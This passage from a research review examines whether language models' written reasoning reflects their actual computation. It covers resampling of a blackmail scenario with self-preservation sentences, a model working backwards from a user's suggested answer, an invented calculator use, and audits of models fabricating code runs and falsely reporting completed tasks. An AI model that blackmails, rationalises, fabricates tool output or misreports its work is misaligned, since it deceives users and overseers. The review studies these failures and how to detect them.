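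Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Removing them changed the outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, two samples of 100 from the same evenly split yes/no choice differ by about 0.01 on average through chance. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect, although ordinary counterfactual importance had shown little difference between the types of sentence.

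Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are closer to rationalisations than to causes. Their results are good evidence that the sentences had little effect in this scenario, but weaker evidence about whether self-preservation motivated the model. The emails announcing the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout, so a model could act to prevent the wipe without writing that it wanted to survive. The researchers call their result a null finding and accept that the model's internal state may differ from its text.

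The contrast with plans comes partly from how the measure works. If no sentence in a continuation resembles a plan to threaten Kyle, the continuation will rarely end with a threat to Kyle. Selecting such continuations would therefore make plans look important even if the choice of blackmail was already fixed earlier and the model was only writing out the details.

### Hand-made and resampled replacements

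Macar and colleagues also directly compared text edits with resampling. At the five most important positions in each trace, they inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. These sentences were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they resampled at the same positions until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning.

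The first three kinds mostly had effects close to zero on the blackmail rate. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail entirely in some cases. The researchers also checked how the model reacted immediately after each insertion, and repeated this on MATH problems:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect (%) | Blackmail: plan changed (%) | MATH: no effect (%) | MATH: plan changed (%) |
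|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the other kinds. On mathematics, it ignored resampled sentences most often, and handwritten sentences changed its plan the most. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction may depend less on its context. Most of the text edits described earlier used mathematics or logic problems, so this experiment gives little reason to think that those tests understated the effect of a step because they used handwritten text.

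### Hints that the text never mentions

The unmentioned bias that Turpin and colleagues found could have affected the model's answer through the reasoning or directly. Macar and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by moving the reasoning to a prompt without the bias.

They asked R1-Distill-Qwen-14B each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong, and 100 times without the hint. On 40 questions, the hint raised the share of B answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked one trace that ended in B and never mentioned the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on to the end of the trace.

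The hint can no longer act directly on these continuations, so the copied text must cause any rise in B answers. An earlier post on the experiment, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, gives an example. If the model chooses B 10% of the time on its own and 30% of the time after the first eight sentences of a hinted trace, those sentences have added 20 percentage points. In the experiment's results, the share of B answers usually rose gradually as more text was copied, and no single sentence was responsible. Hinted reasoning also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, so the hint probably made the model less likely to reconsider.

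Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. At each point, the hint slightly raises the chance of a sentence that favours B, and these small effects accumulate. This differs from the backward working that Lindsey and colleagues found, where the suggested answer determined an intermediate value outright.

The experiment clearly shows that the text pushed the model towards B. It is less clear how much the hint had shaped the text, because almost any trace that ends in B would probably do the same. Unhinted traces that reached B by chance would make a good comparison. The post provides some further support by reporting that the sentences that most raised the share of B answers tended to be the ones the hint had most affected.

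In a similar study of hiring, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job, using eight résumés under names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. Models almost never mention ethnic or gender bias in their reasoning. The researchers generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, resampled each sentence only once, and grouped similar sentences to get reliable averages. For one résumé, the reasoning sentence "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points.

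On average, differences in which sentences appeared in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the gap between Black women and white men. That figure comes from a regression, not from resampling, and it may count sentences that accompany a decision without causing it. Macar and colleagues give the example of "Therefore, the answer is no," which accompanies a refusal 99% of the time but has almost no effect of its own.

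These results make it hard to divide reasoning into text the model uses and text it doesn't. The hinted traces left out a cause of the model's answer, but the model still relied on them, and they continued to influence it after the hint was gone. Testing one sentence at a time could show almost no effect anywhere in such a trace, because each sentence contributes so little.

When the answer in a trace was right, deleting a check that confirmed it changes nothing. In the comments under the post, one of its authors argues that the check may still have been useful if it would have changed the answer in, say, 1% to 10% of similar problems. Deciding whether a check was useful therefore requires looking at many runs.

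### Noise, thresholds and joint effects

Even 100 continuations give a fairly rough estimate. If the model answers correctly half the time, the standard error is 5 percentage points for one set of 100 and about 7 for the difference between two sets. In a trace of 144 sentences, about seven would pass a conventional 5% significance test even if none had any effect. Discarding near-copies shrinks the samples further, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements remain.

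*Legibility is Not Interpretability* uses only 50 continuations per step but pools them across neighbouring steps. It treats the chance of the original answer as constant over runs of steps and looks for the points where it jumps. A step counts as consequential only if there is at least a 95% probability that the jump exceeds 10 percentage points. Such steps were relatively rare.

The similarity threshold is another weak point, because setting it at the median guarantees that about half of all replacements count as different, however alike they are. The embeddings may also be nearly identical for "24 - 5" and "24 + 5", which lead to different answers, and far apart for two sentences that make the same point in different words.

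Redundancy is a problem for resampling, as it is for text edits. If the model writes twice, in different words, that it has to subtract, each sentence may score close to zero, even though the model would often go wrong if both were missing. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* therefore tests groups of steps, deleting everything outside a chosen group to see whether that group is enough for the model to reach its answer.

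*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought* (2025) also found signs of redundancy when it replaced steps with corrupted ones and let the model continue. A step scored high if corrupting it repeatedly turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On ten questions, pruning the reasoning raised the average score of the remaining steps from 0.41 to 0.88. Some of that rise probably came simply from dropping low-scoring steps, so the rise alone does not measure redundancy.

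The computation required limits all of these methods. Resampling every sentence of an average trace in *Thought Anchors* takes about 14,400 continuations. If these are as long as the text they replace, the model must generate roughly 30 million tokens to analyse one solution of about 4,200 tokens.

### A cheaper method that keeps the text fixed

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid generating any new text. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes one sentence from a finished trace, runs the model once over what remains, and records how likely the model still was to write each later sentence. In its basic form, the effect of sentence $y_\tau$ on a later sentence $y_t$ comes down to a subtraction:

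$$\beta_{\tau,t} = \frac{1}{|y_t|}\Big[\log P(y_t \mid \text{all earlier text}) - \log P(y_t \mid \text{all earlier text except } y_\tau)\Big]$$

where $|y_t|$ is the number of tokens in $y_t$. The paper obtains these scores from a linear regression, which can also use runs with two sentences missing. For a trace of 144 sentences, the basic method needs about 150 runs over existing text, one for each sentence of the trace and the question.

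AttriCoT scores every pair of sentences, so it can find links that a test of the final answer misses. For example, deleting "3 x 8 = 24" might make "24 - 5 = 19" less likely. The answer would still be 19 because the second sentence states it, but AttriCoT would record the link between the two sentences.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues compared AttriCoT with another method from *Thought Anchors* that blocks the model's attention to a sentence and measures how its later predictions change. They deleted the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the target sentence fell. AttriCoT did better in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, though sometimes only slightly. Adding runs with two sentences missing doubled the computation and improved the scores by at most about 1%.

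This comparison favours AttriCoT because the method ranks sentences by nearly the same quantity that the evaluation measures. The comparison also left out resampling, which can give quite different results from methods that keep the text fixed, such as attention blocking. Bogdan and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.20 between attention blocking and resampling, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

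Unlike resampling, which tests whether the model would still reach the same answer after a deletion, AttriCoT tests whether it would still write the same words. Without "3 x 8 = 24", a model may be less likely to write "24 - 5 = 19" but still work out 19 in other words. AttriCoT is probably most useful for choosing which sentences in a long trace are worth resampling.

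## Tracing the computation behind a hinted answer

Editing or resampling the line "3 x 8 = 24" can show that a model uses the 24, but not whether it got the 24 by multiplying. To find out, researchers have to trace the token back through the layers that produced it. The most detailed method is the attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one, and Lindsey and colleagues used the method on three short chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Haiku. One is the cosine problem mentioned earlier, in which the model worked backwards from a suggested answer.

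### How to build an attribution graph

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because they typically respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's multi-layer perceptrons. It consists of "features", artificial neurons that are inactive most of the time and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the imitated perceptron output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

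$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The sum lets a feature contribute to its own layer and all later ones, which makes the resulting graphs simpler. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises activating many features at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which usually only about a hundred are active at a given token.

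The researchers then build a graph for one output token on one prompt:

1. Run the prompt through the model, and record whatever the transcoder gets wrong as "error nodes". Copy the model's attention patterns unchanged. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the real one on this prompt.
2. Draw an edge from every active feature, prompt token and error node to each later feature or output that it affects directly.
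3. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs 20% of the behaviour explained.
4. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
5. Suppress a group in the real model, and check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The weight of an edge from a source $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation $a_s$ times a fixed connection strength $w_{s \to t}$. The weights of all edges into a feature add up to its total input $h_t$:

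$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a feature for "5" has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.3 to a feature for dividing by 5. The edge between them has a weight of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the only other edge into the division feature has a weight of −0.1, that feature's total input is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

Lindsey and colleagues demonstrate the check in the last step with the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model wrote "Sacramento", the specific answer expected from the graph.

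The check is necessary because the replacement model can give the right output by a different mechanism. It matches the original model exactly on the prompt because of the error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues tested transcoders without such corrections, leaving out the tokens that were easiest to predict. The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts.

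### Three ways to arrive at an 8

In each of the three chains of thought, the model answers a question of the form floor(5 × something), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. Each time, it writes an 8 just after a decimal point, and Lindsey and colleagues traced where that 8 came from.

In the square-root question, the user asked for floor(5 × √0.64) and said they had worked it out by hand as 4. The model wrote that the root is 0.8, that 5 times 0.8 is 4, and that the user was right. The graph for the 8 in 0.8 ran from features for 64 and square roots to a group the researchers labelled "sqrt(64) → 8". The model had taken the square root, as it said, and had not derived the 8 from the user's 4.

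The other two questions asked for floor(5 × cos(23423)), which the model can't compute directly. Without a suggested answer, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, to get −0.8939. It then multiplied this by 5 to get −4.4695 and rounded down to −5. The arithmetic after the invented value is correct, but the graph showed no sign that the model had really calculated the cosine. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They accept that the model may have done some calculation that the graph missed, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines.

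When the user said they had got 4, the model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, that 5 times this was about 4, and that this confirmed the user's calculation. The graph shows the reverse order. The 4 in the user's message and the 5 by which the model was about to multiply both fed features for dividing by 5. These led to a group labelled "4/5 → 0.8", then to one that promotes the token 8. In effect, the model solved for the cosine $c$ that would produce the suggested answer:

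$$5c = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

Any value from 0.8 up to, but not including, 1 would have rounded down to 4. The model wrote the value that makes $5c$ exactly 4. The cosine of 23,423 radians is in fact about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. (If the user had meant degrees, the answer would be 4, but the cosine would be about 0.92.)

To check the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each of its five groups of features in turn, setting the features to −5 times their normal activation. Before suppression, the model gave the token 8 a probability of 67% and the token 9 a probability of 13%. They report that 8 was no longer the most likely token in any of the five tests, and its probability never exceeded 9%. The most likely token became 4 in three tests (80%, 89% and 97%), 9 in one (45%) and 3 in one (61%).

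All five groups therefore mattered to the 8. The tests are weaker evidence that the model was dividing, because such a strong push on features for numbers could disrupt many kinds of calculation. Changing the user's suggestion is a better test of that, since division predicts a particular value each time:

| Suggested answer | Written value of cos(23423) | Final answer | Written value of √0.64 | Final answer |
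|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

The cosine the model writes is always the suggested answer divided by 5. The square root it writes is 0.8 whatever the user suggests, although its text shows hesitation. When told that the answer was 3, the model wrote that its original calculation had been wrong but still gave 4.

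The row for 3 is the biggest problem for anyone who grades only final answers. In that row, the model answers the cosine question correctly but gives a wrong cosine, 0.6, which it took from the user.

The graph explains only how the model produced the 8, not how it produced its final 4. The model may have multiplied the written 0.8 by 5, copied the user's 4, or done some of both. The 0.8 could well be a step that the final answer depends on but whose origin the text misdescribes.

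### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. They chose their examples from these successes and describe them as existence proofs. Even in these examples, they say, the simplified diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model does. In the cosine case, they also had a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor looking through ordinary conversations would not have. The result shows that a model can work backwards from a hint, but not how often models do so. It also comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an October 2024 model that wrote only a few lines of working, unlike current reasoning models.

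Because the method freezes attention patterns, the graph shows that the user's 4 contributed to the 8, but not why the model attended to the 4. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or for using hints played a role, but their method couldn't find them. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) presented a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and to add those explanations to the graphs.

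The method is also laborious. Each graph covers one token, so a complete account of a 4,000-token trace would take 4,000 graphs, each with hundreds of nodes even after pruning. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a free library that generates the graphs for popular open-weight models, so other groups can use the method without access to Claude. Someone still has to interpret each graph, unless a simpler signal can replace it.

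### Detecting hint-driven answers with probes

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to look for such a signal instead of tracing the detailed path. They asked Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once for each option with a hint pointing to that option. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an earlier reply in which the model seemed to have already chosen the option, or a tag in the prompt that marked the option as correct.

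Comparing the two answers gives three main categories:

- Motivated: the model switches to the hinted option.
- Aligned: the model chooses the hinted option, and had chosen it without the hint too.
- Resistant: the model keeps its original answer, which differs from the hint.

The models rarely switched to an option that the hint had not named, so the hint itself, and not just the altered prompt, probably caused the switches to the hinted option. Resistance was most common on algebra problems, and motivated answers were much more common on questions about everyday knowledge. This fits the earlier examples, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku ignored the suggested answer for the square root, which it could calculate, and relied on it for the cosine, which it could not.

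A reader who sees only the hinted response can identify a resistant answer but can't tell a motivated answer from an aligned one, because both end with the hinted option and the text may give good reasons for it. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested whether activations could be used to distinguish the two. They trained a non-linear probe that repeatedly fits a predictor and then gives more weight to the directions in the activations that most affected its predictions. For most benchmarks, they used 3,200 questions for training and validation and another 800 for testing. They removed traces in which a keyword search found a mention of the hint.

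For comparison, they gave the full text to GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and asked it to judge the same thing. A probe on the activations at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano. A probe on the activations before the reasoning, which had to predict whether the model would switch to the hinted option, did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full text.

This is decent evidence that the activations contain information about the hint's influence that is hard to find in the text. It is weaker evidence about how well a text monitor could do, because GPT-5-nano is a small model and the researchers had removed the traces with the most obvious clue. They had also trained the probes on thousands of labelled examples with the same kinds of hint, so the probes might do worse on a form of influence that was not in the training data.

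The early probe runs before the model has written any reasons, so it can't be detecting a rationalisation. It may be detecting that the model finds the question hard or leans towards an option other than the hinted one, either of which would help predict a switch. The probe would still be useful as a warning, and Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest using it to stop a response before the model spends tokens on it. But unlike the cosine graph, it doesn't show the steps by which a hint works.

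They also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. For Qwen and Gemma, these were more than 86% accurate at the end of the reasoning, even when the model did not follow the hint, so they were not just detecting the answer the model was about to give. For the same reason, finding the hint in the activations does not show that the hint determined the answer.

Accuracy at identifying the hinted option was high at the start of the reasoning, fell to near chance in the middle and rose again towards the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin take this to mean that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. That seems plausible, but the hint stays in the prompt, so the model can retrieve it through attention at any time. The hint could therefore still affect the text in the middle despite the low accuracy there, for example in the gradual way that Macar and colleagues found.

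### Comparing circuits with sentences

Another approach keeps the attribution graphs and automates their interpretation. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, give each chain of thought a single score for how far the model's internal computation seems to differ from its sentences. Their method, CIE-Scorer, works like this:

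1. In each sentence, discard the tokens that the model was most certain about.
2. Replace each remaining token with an alternative, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions change. Keep the few tokens with the largest effect, giving some extra weight to the uncertain ones.
3. Trace one small attribution graph per sentence, working back from the last of these tokens.
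4. Use a neural network to compress each graph into a list of numbers. Make a second list for the same sentence by averaging the model's activations over its tokens at a middle layer.
5. Link the sentences into two larger graphs, one from each set of lists, and measure how hard it is to match one to the other.

A large mismatch counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. In symbols, the last step compares an internal graph $G^{\text{int}}$ with an external graph $G^{\text{ext}}$. Both use the same rule for the link from sentence $i$ to a later sentence $j$:

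$$A_{ij} = \mathbb{1}[\,j = i+1\,] + \lambda \max\left(0, \cos(x_i, x_j)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of numbers for sentence $i$. Every sentence links to the next one, and sentences with similar lists get stronger links. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much similarity affects a link's strength.

Shen and colleagues report the best performance on four datasets from FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark for detecting unfaithful chains of thought, with less computation than tracing every token. Selecting a few tokens per sentence makes tracing practical for longer texts. But it isn't clear that a high score means what its name suggests. The "external" side consists of the model's own activations while it processes the sentences, so the method compares two internal quantities and never directly checks what the words mean. A mismatch could arise because the two quantities record different kinds of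 information.

The labels are another weak point. Shen and colleagues say the task they adopt labels each chain by observable signals of unfaithfulness. Agreement with those labels can show that the score is useful, but it can't confirm that the score detects a difference between the text and the computation.

The certainty filter could also drop the numbers whose origin a reader would most want to check. It would probably keep the 8 in the hinted cosine, because the model gave it a probability of only 67%. But in "3 x 8 = 24", the model is almost sure of the 24 by the time it has written the equals sign, so the filter may drop it. Even when the score is right, a reader can learn from it only that something is wrong with a chain, not that the model divided 4 by 5.

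### Models that leave out the hint

Most of the evidence on hints comes from a simpler test that uses only the text. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint and relied on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often didn't mention the hint.

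A 2026 replication covered thirty models, including much newer ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All thirty still followed some incorrect hints, and all disclosed a hint more often when it led them to a wrong answer than when it led them to a right one. The median gap was 34 percentage points.

Part of that gap comes from the test's design. The test gives a correct hint only on questions the model first got wrong, but models sometimes get such questions right on a second attempt without help. The test then counts the model as hiding a hint it may not have needed. Leaving out those questions reduced the gap to 19 points, but it remained in every model.

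The rates are less certain than the pattern. For the same DeepSeek-R1 responses, the measured disclosure rate was far lower with Claude 3 Opus as the judge than with the newer Claude Opus 4.8. The replication also could not reproduce how often R1 followed incorrect hints in the original study. For many of the newest models, only a summary of the reasoning is available, so a hint missing from the summary may have been mentioned in the full reasoning.

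### Does silence about a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that these tests mistake an incomplete account for a false one. A transformer does a lot of computation in parallel, and a few sentences have to leave most of it out. On this view, a text that gives real reasons for an answer may still reflect how the model reasoned, even if it doesn't mention the professor who suggested that answer.

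The experiments used three small models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, and three sets of fairly easy questions. The hint was a professor's opinion, a tag in the prompt that gave the answer, or black squares marking the "correct" option in the examples and the question. In at least 80% of the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, it did not mention the hint in its text.

Zaman and Srivastava then applied other tests to the texts that didn't mention the hint. Replacing the text with dots changed the answer in about 20% to 40% of cases for Llama 3.2 3B with the professor hint, and generally in less than 20% for the other two models. Figures were higher with FUR, a method that retrains the model to make one reasoning step less likely, then checks whether the answer it gives without written reasoning changes. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the texts the researchers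 could test contained a step for which this retraining changed the answer.

FUR is lenient because it counts the whole text as faithful if even one step is influential. It also uses answers that the model gives without the text, so it tests whether the model draws on the knowledge behind a step. Neither FUR nor the test with dots shows that the text describes how the model reached its answer.

Their next argument is that models would mention the hint if they had more room. They generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses that followed the hint would mention it:

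$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer and $c$ is the number of those that mention the hint. With the professor hint, Gemma came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the tags and the black squares, extra responses made little difference.

The rise for Gemma is weak support for the argument. More responses do not give any single response more room, and the chance of at least one mention goes up with $k$ whenever mentions are possible but not certain. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, sixteen responses would give

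$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

A user or a monitor normally sees one response, and would miss the hint 87% of the time.

Their best evidence comes from separating the two routes from the hint to the answer. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given a question $x$ and a text $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with the hint. On average over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

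For example, suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither change, 0.30 when only the hint is added to the question, and 0.40 when only the hinted text is swapped in. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.30. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and set of questions, although none of the texts mentioned the hint. The direct effect was generally larger with the tags, which state the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares.

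This agrees with what Macar and colleagues found when they moved hinted reasoning to a prompt without the hint. It also gives Zaman and Srivastava good reason to defend written reasoning that leaves the hint out.

The cosine case shows the limit of that defence. If someone pasted the line "cos(23423) ≈ 0.8" into the same question without the user's suggestion, the model would very probably multiply by 5 and answer 4, so the text would have a large indirect effect. It would still misdescribe the calculation, because it presents the 0.8 as an estimate of the cosine and the 4 as a result that confirms the user's work. The model had derived the 0.8 from the user's 4, so the confirmation was circular. Adding "I also considered your answer" would not fix this, because an accurate text would have to say that the model chose 0.8 to make the answer come out as 4.

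The last line of the cosine text mentions the user's calculation, so a disclosure test that accepted any mention of the hint would pass it. Zaman and Srivastava and the 2026 replication used stricter tests, which require that the hint contributed to the reasoning and don't count a mention in a final comparison. The cosine text fails under that rule, and the graph suggests that it should.

When the user didn't suggest an answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have used a calculator. A disclosure test doesn't apply to that response, because there was no hint to disclose.

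## Checking whether a stated calculation was carried out

Claude 3.5 Haiku had no calculator, so its claim to have used one was false whatever number it wrote next. Most cases take more work to settle. Suppose a shop orders 347 packs of 28 pens and asks a model how many pens that makes. The right number is 9,716, and three quite different responses could all give 9,816:

- "347 x 20 = 6,940 and 347 x 8 = 2,876, which makes 9,816." This is a miscalculation. The second product should be 2,776, and the rest is correct.
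- "347 x 28 comes to 9,816." The model states a value without showing any calculation behind it.
- "I ran this in Python and got 9,816." If the model never ran any Python, it invented the run.

How to fix a faulty calculation depends on what caused it. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), reasoning models predicted the output of programs by working through them in text. Giving the models a tool corrected 58% of the failures that the study classed as computation errors. In the other 42%, either the arithmetic was not the only problem or the tool didn't help with it. An invented value resembles the false premises that steered models wrote to support their new answers more than it resembles a computation error. An invented run also falsely reports an event outside the model.

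The following checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding:

1. Recompute the value from the steps on the page.
2. See whether the value appeared before the steps that are supposed to produce it.
3. Compare any claimed run with the log of what the software executed.
4. Change the value and see whether the answer changes.
5. If the activations are available, look for the value there.

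### Numbers that the visible steps do not produce

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) collected many reasoning traces that are easy to recompute. They gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many items there were. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

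For 117 of the set-ups with reasoning switched on, they retrieved stored traces from the provider's archive. They used a language model to help classify all 697 traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 434 of these (62%), the returned number could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some traces described a method without doing any arithmetic, some broke off early, some contradicted the answer, and some confirmed a number the model had written before it counted anything.

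Dai and Fan also sorted the 697 traces by how they failed:

| Group | What the trace shows | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Answer detached from the working | A number comes first, and every later check agrees with it | 57 |
| Answer detached from the working | A description of a method, with no work to check | 47 |
| Model counts its own output | It miscopies the sequence and counts the copy | 26 |
| Model counts its own output | It keeps numbering items past the real end | 96 |
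| Model counts its own output | It stops at a round total | 125 |
| Real count with a slip | It gets the size of the last block wrong | 95 |
| Real count with a slip | It applies a correct formula to a number it never measured | 56 |
| No usable answer | It recounts until the token budget runs out | 140 |
| No usable answer | Its answer never reaches the reply | 55 |

Only 104 traces are in the "detached" group, so at least 330 of the 434 underivable cases come from the other groups. The 434 is therefore not a count of invented numbers. A trace that the token limit cut short, for example, may be underivable because the working is unfinished. For some providers, the archive holds only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out steps that are in the full trace.

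A value can also pass recomputation even though the model never properly worked it out. In the 56 traces with a correct formula, a model might write that there are 119 commas and therefore 120 items. The addition is right, but the 119 is a guess, so a reader has to follow each input back to the question as well as check the arithmetic.

It is also necessary to check that the model used the method it named. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asked models how far downwind someone could smell a factory chimney's emissions, a question that required Turner's coefficients. In 23 responses, the models used Briggs's coefficients instead, and in 21 of those they called the coefficients Turner's. Most of the 23 gave about 0.47 km instead of the correct 0.54 km, and recomputing the formulas as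 written would have confirmed the wrong distance.

### Numbers that come before their derivation

The 57 traces that named a number first make up 8% of the wrong answers. In these traces, a model might count in groups of ten and then count the commas, and both counts would match the number it had named. Dai and Fan argue that this agreement doesn't test the number, because the same model wrote both checks and was already committed to the result.

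This reading is fair for traces where the number was wrong and every check agreed with it. But the 697 traces all come from wrong answers. If a model named a wrong number, counted, and corrected itself, its answer would usually be right and its trace would be excluded. The figures therefore can't show how often a check leads a model to change an early number.

An early number may also come from a real calculation that the model did before writing, or it may be a first guess, like the ones Scalena and colleagues found before the point where the answer settles. Finding 9,816 in the first line shows that the number didn't originate in the later working, but it doesn't show where it came from.

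### Runs that never happened

Claims about running code are easier to refute than claims about thinking, because researchers can check a log to see whether a run took place. Ran and colleagues used this kind of check in their main experiment, a set of 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. In one mode, each model solved the problem in prose. In the other, it wrote a Python function, which the researchers' software ran after the model had finished its response. A model that reported the output of a successful run in its response therefore could not have seen that output.

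They looked for invented runs in three stages:

1. They searched the stored responses of eight model set-ups for wording that presented a result as the output of a completed run. This flagged 26 responses.
2. Two automated annotators judged each one. A response counted as fabricated if it presented a completed run as fact, and as honest if it hedged, announced a plan, worked by hand or described the form of the output. The annotators agreed on 25 of the 26.
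3. Two experts in the field reviewed every response that was still classed as fabricated, along with the code the software had run, its output when replayed and the grade. They confirmed all ten.

Eight of the ten fabrications came from ClimateGPT, a pair of models with 13 and 70 billion parameters adapted to climate science. The other two came from Qwen-3.6-27B, one with reasoning on and one with it off. Two of the ten were repeats of the same fabrication in a second run, so there were eight distinct cases.

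In one case, the larger ClimateGPT wrote a correct function and then invented a grading program that reported a result of 1,500,000. The response passed because the function actually returns 0.000005, the right answer. In another case, the model printed two separate sessions that both gave 0.05, as if one confirmed the other. Its function actually returns 0.2333, and the correct answer is 1.29.

The Qwen response with reasoning is harder to classify. It contained nine outputs and a claim that the code produced them, but they differed from the replayed output at about the seventh digit. The run was invented, but the model had probably calculated the values approximately in some other way, since it is very unlikely to get six digits right by guessing.

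The researchers found no invented runs in the frontier models, the most capable ones they tested. That finding is narrow because they searched only the responses for particular wording. They deliberately left out the reasoning traces, so a model could have invented a run while reasoning and never mentioned it in its response. They say the audit shows that the behaviour occurs but doesn't measure how often.

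### Reports of the same behaviour in reasoning models

Other first-hand reports cover large reasoning models, mostly ones from 2025. *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (2025) describes giving DeepSeek-R1 a tool for looking up the functions of an optimisation library. Its responses occasionally included function calls it had not made, with made-up output. It also seldom used the tool, which the study attributes to the model's high confidence in its own responses.

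OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that o3, the company's previous reasoning model, sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken or tasks it had completed. OpenAI tested this by giving models tasks they could not fully do, then measuring the share of responses that misrepresented what had happened:

| Test | o3 (%) | gpt-5-thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47 | 17 |
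| Browsing with broken tools | 61 | 11 |
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 87 | 9 |

The chart test is the most useful one here because a model can't have calculated a value from a missing chart, whatever steps it describes. The other two tests cover many kinds of false claim, so their rates don't measure how often the models claimed a run that never happened. OpenAI had also trained gpt-5-thinking to admit failure in situations like these, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other situations.

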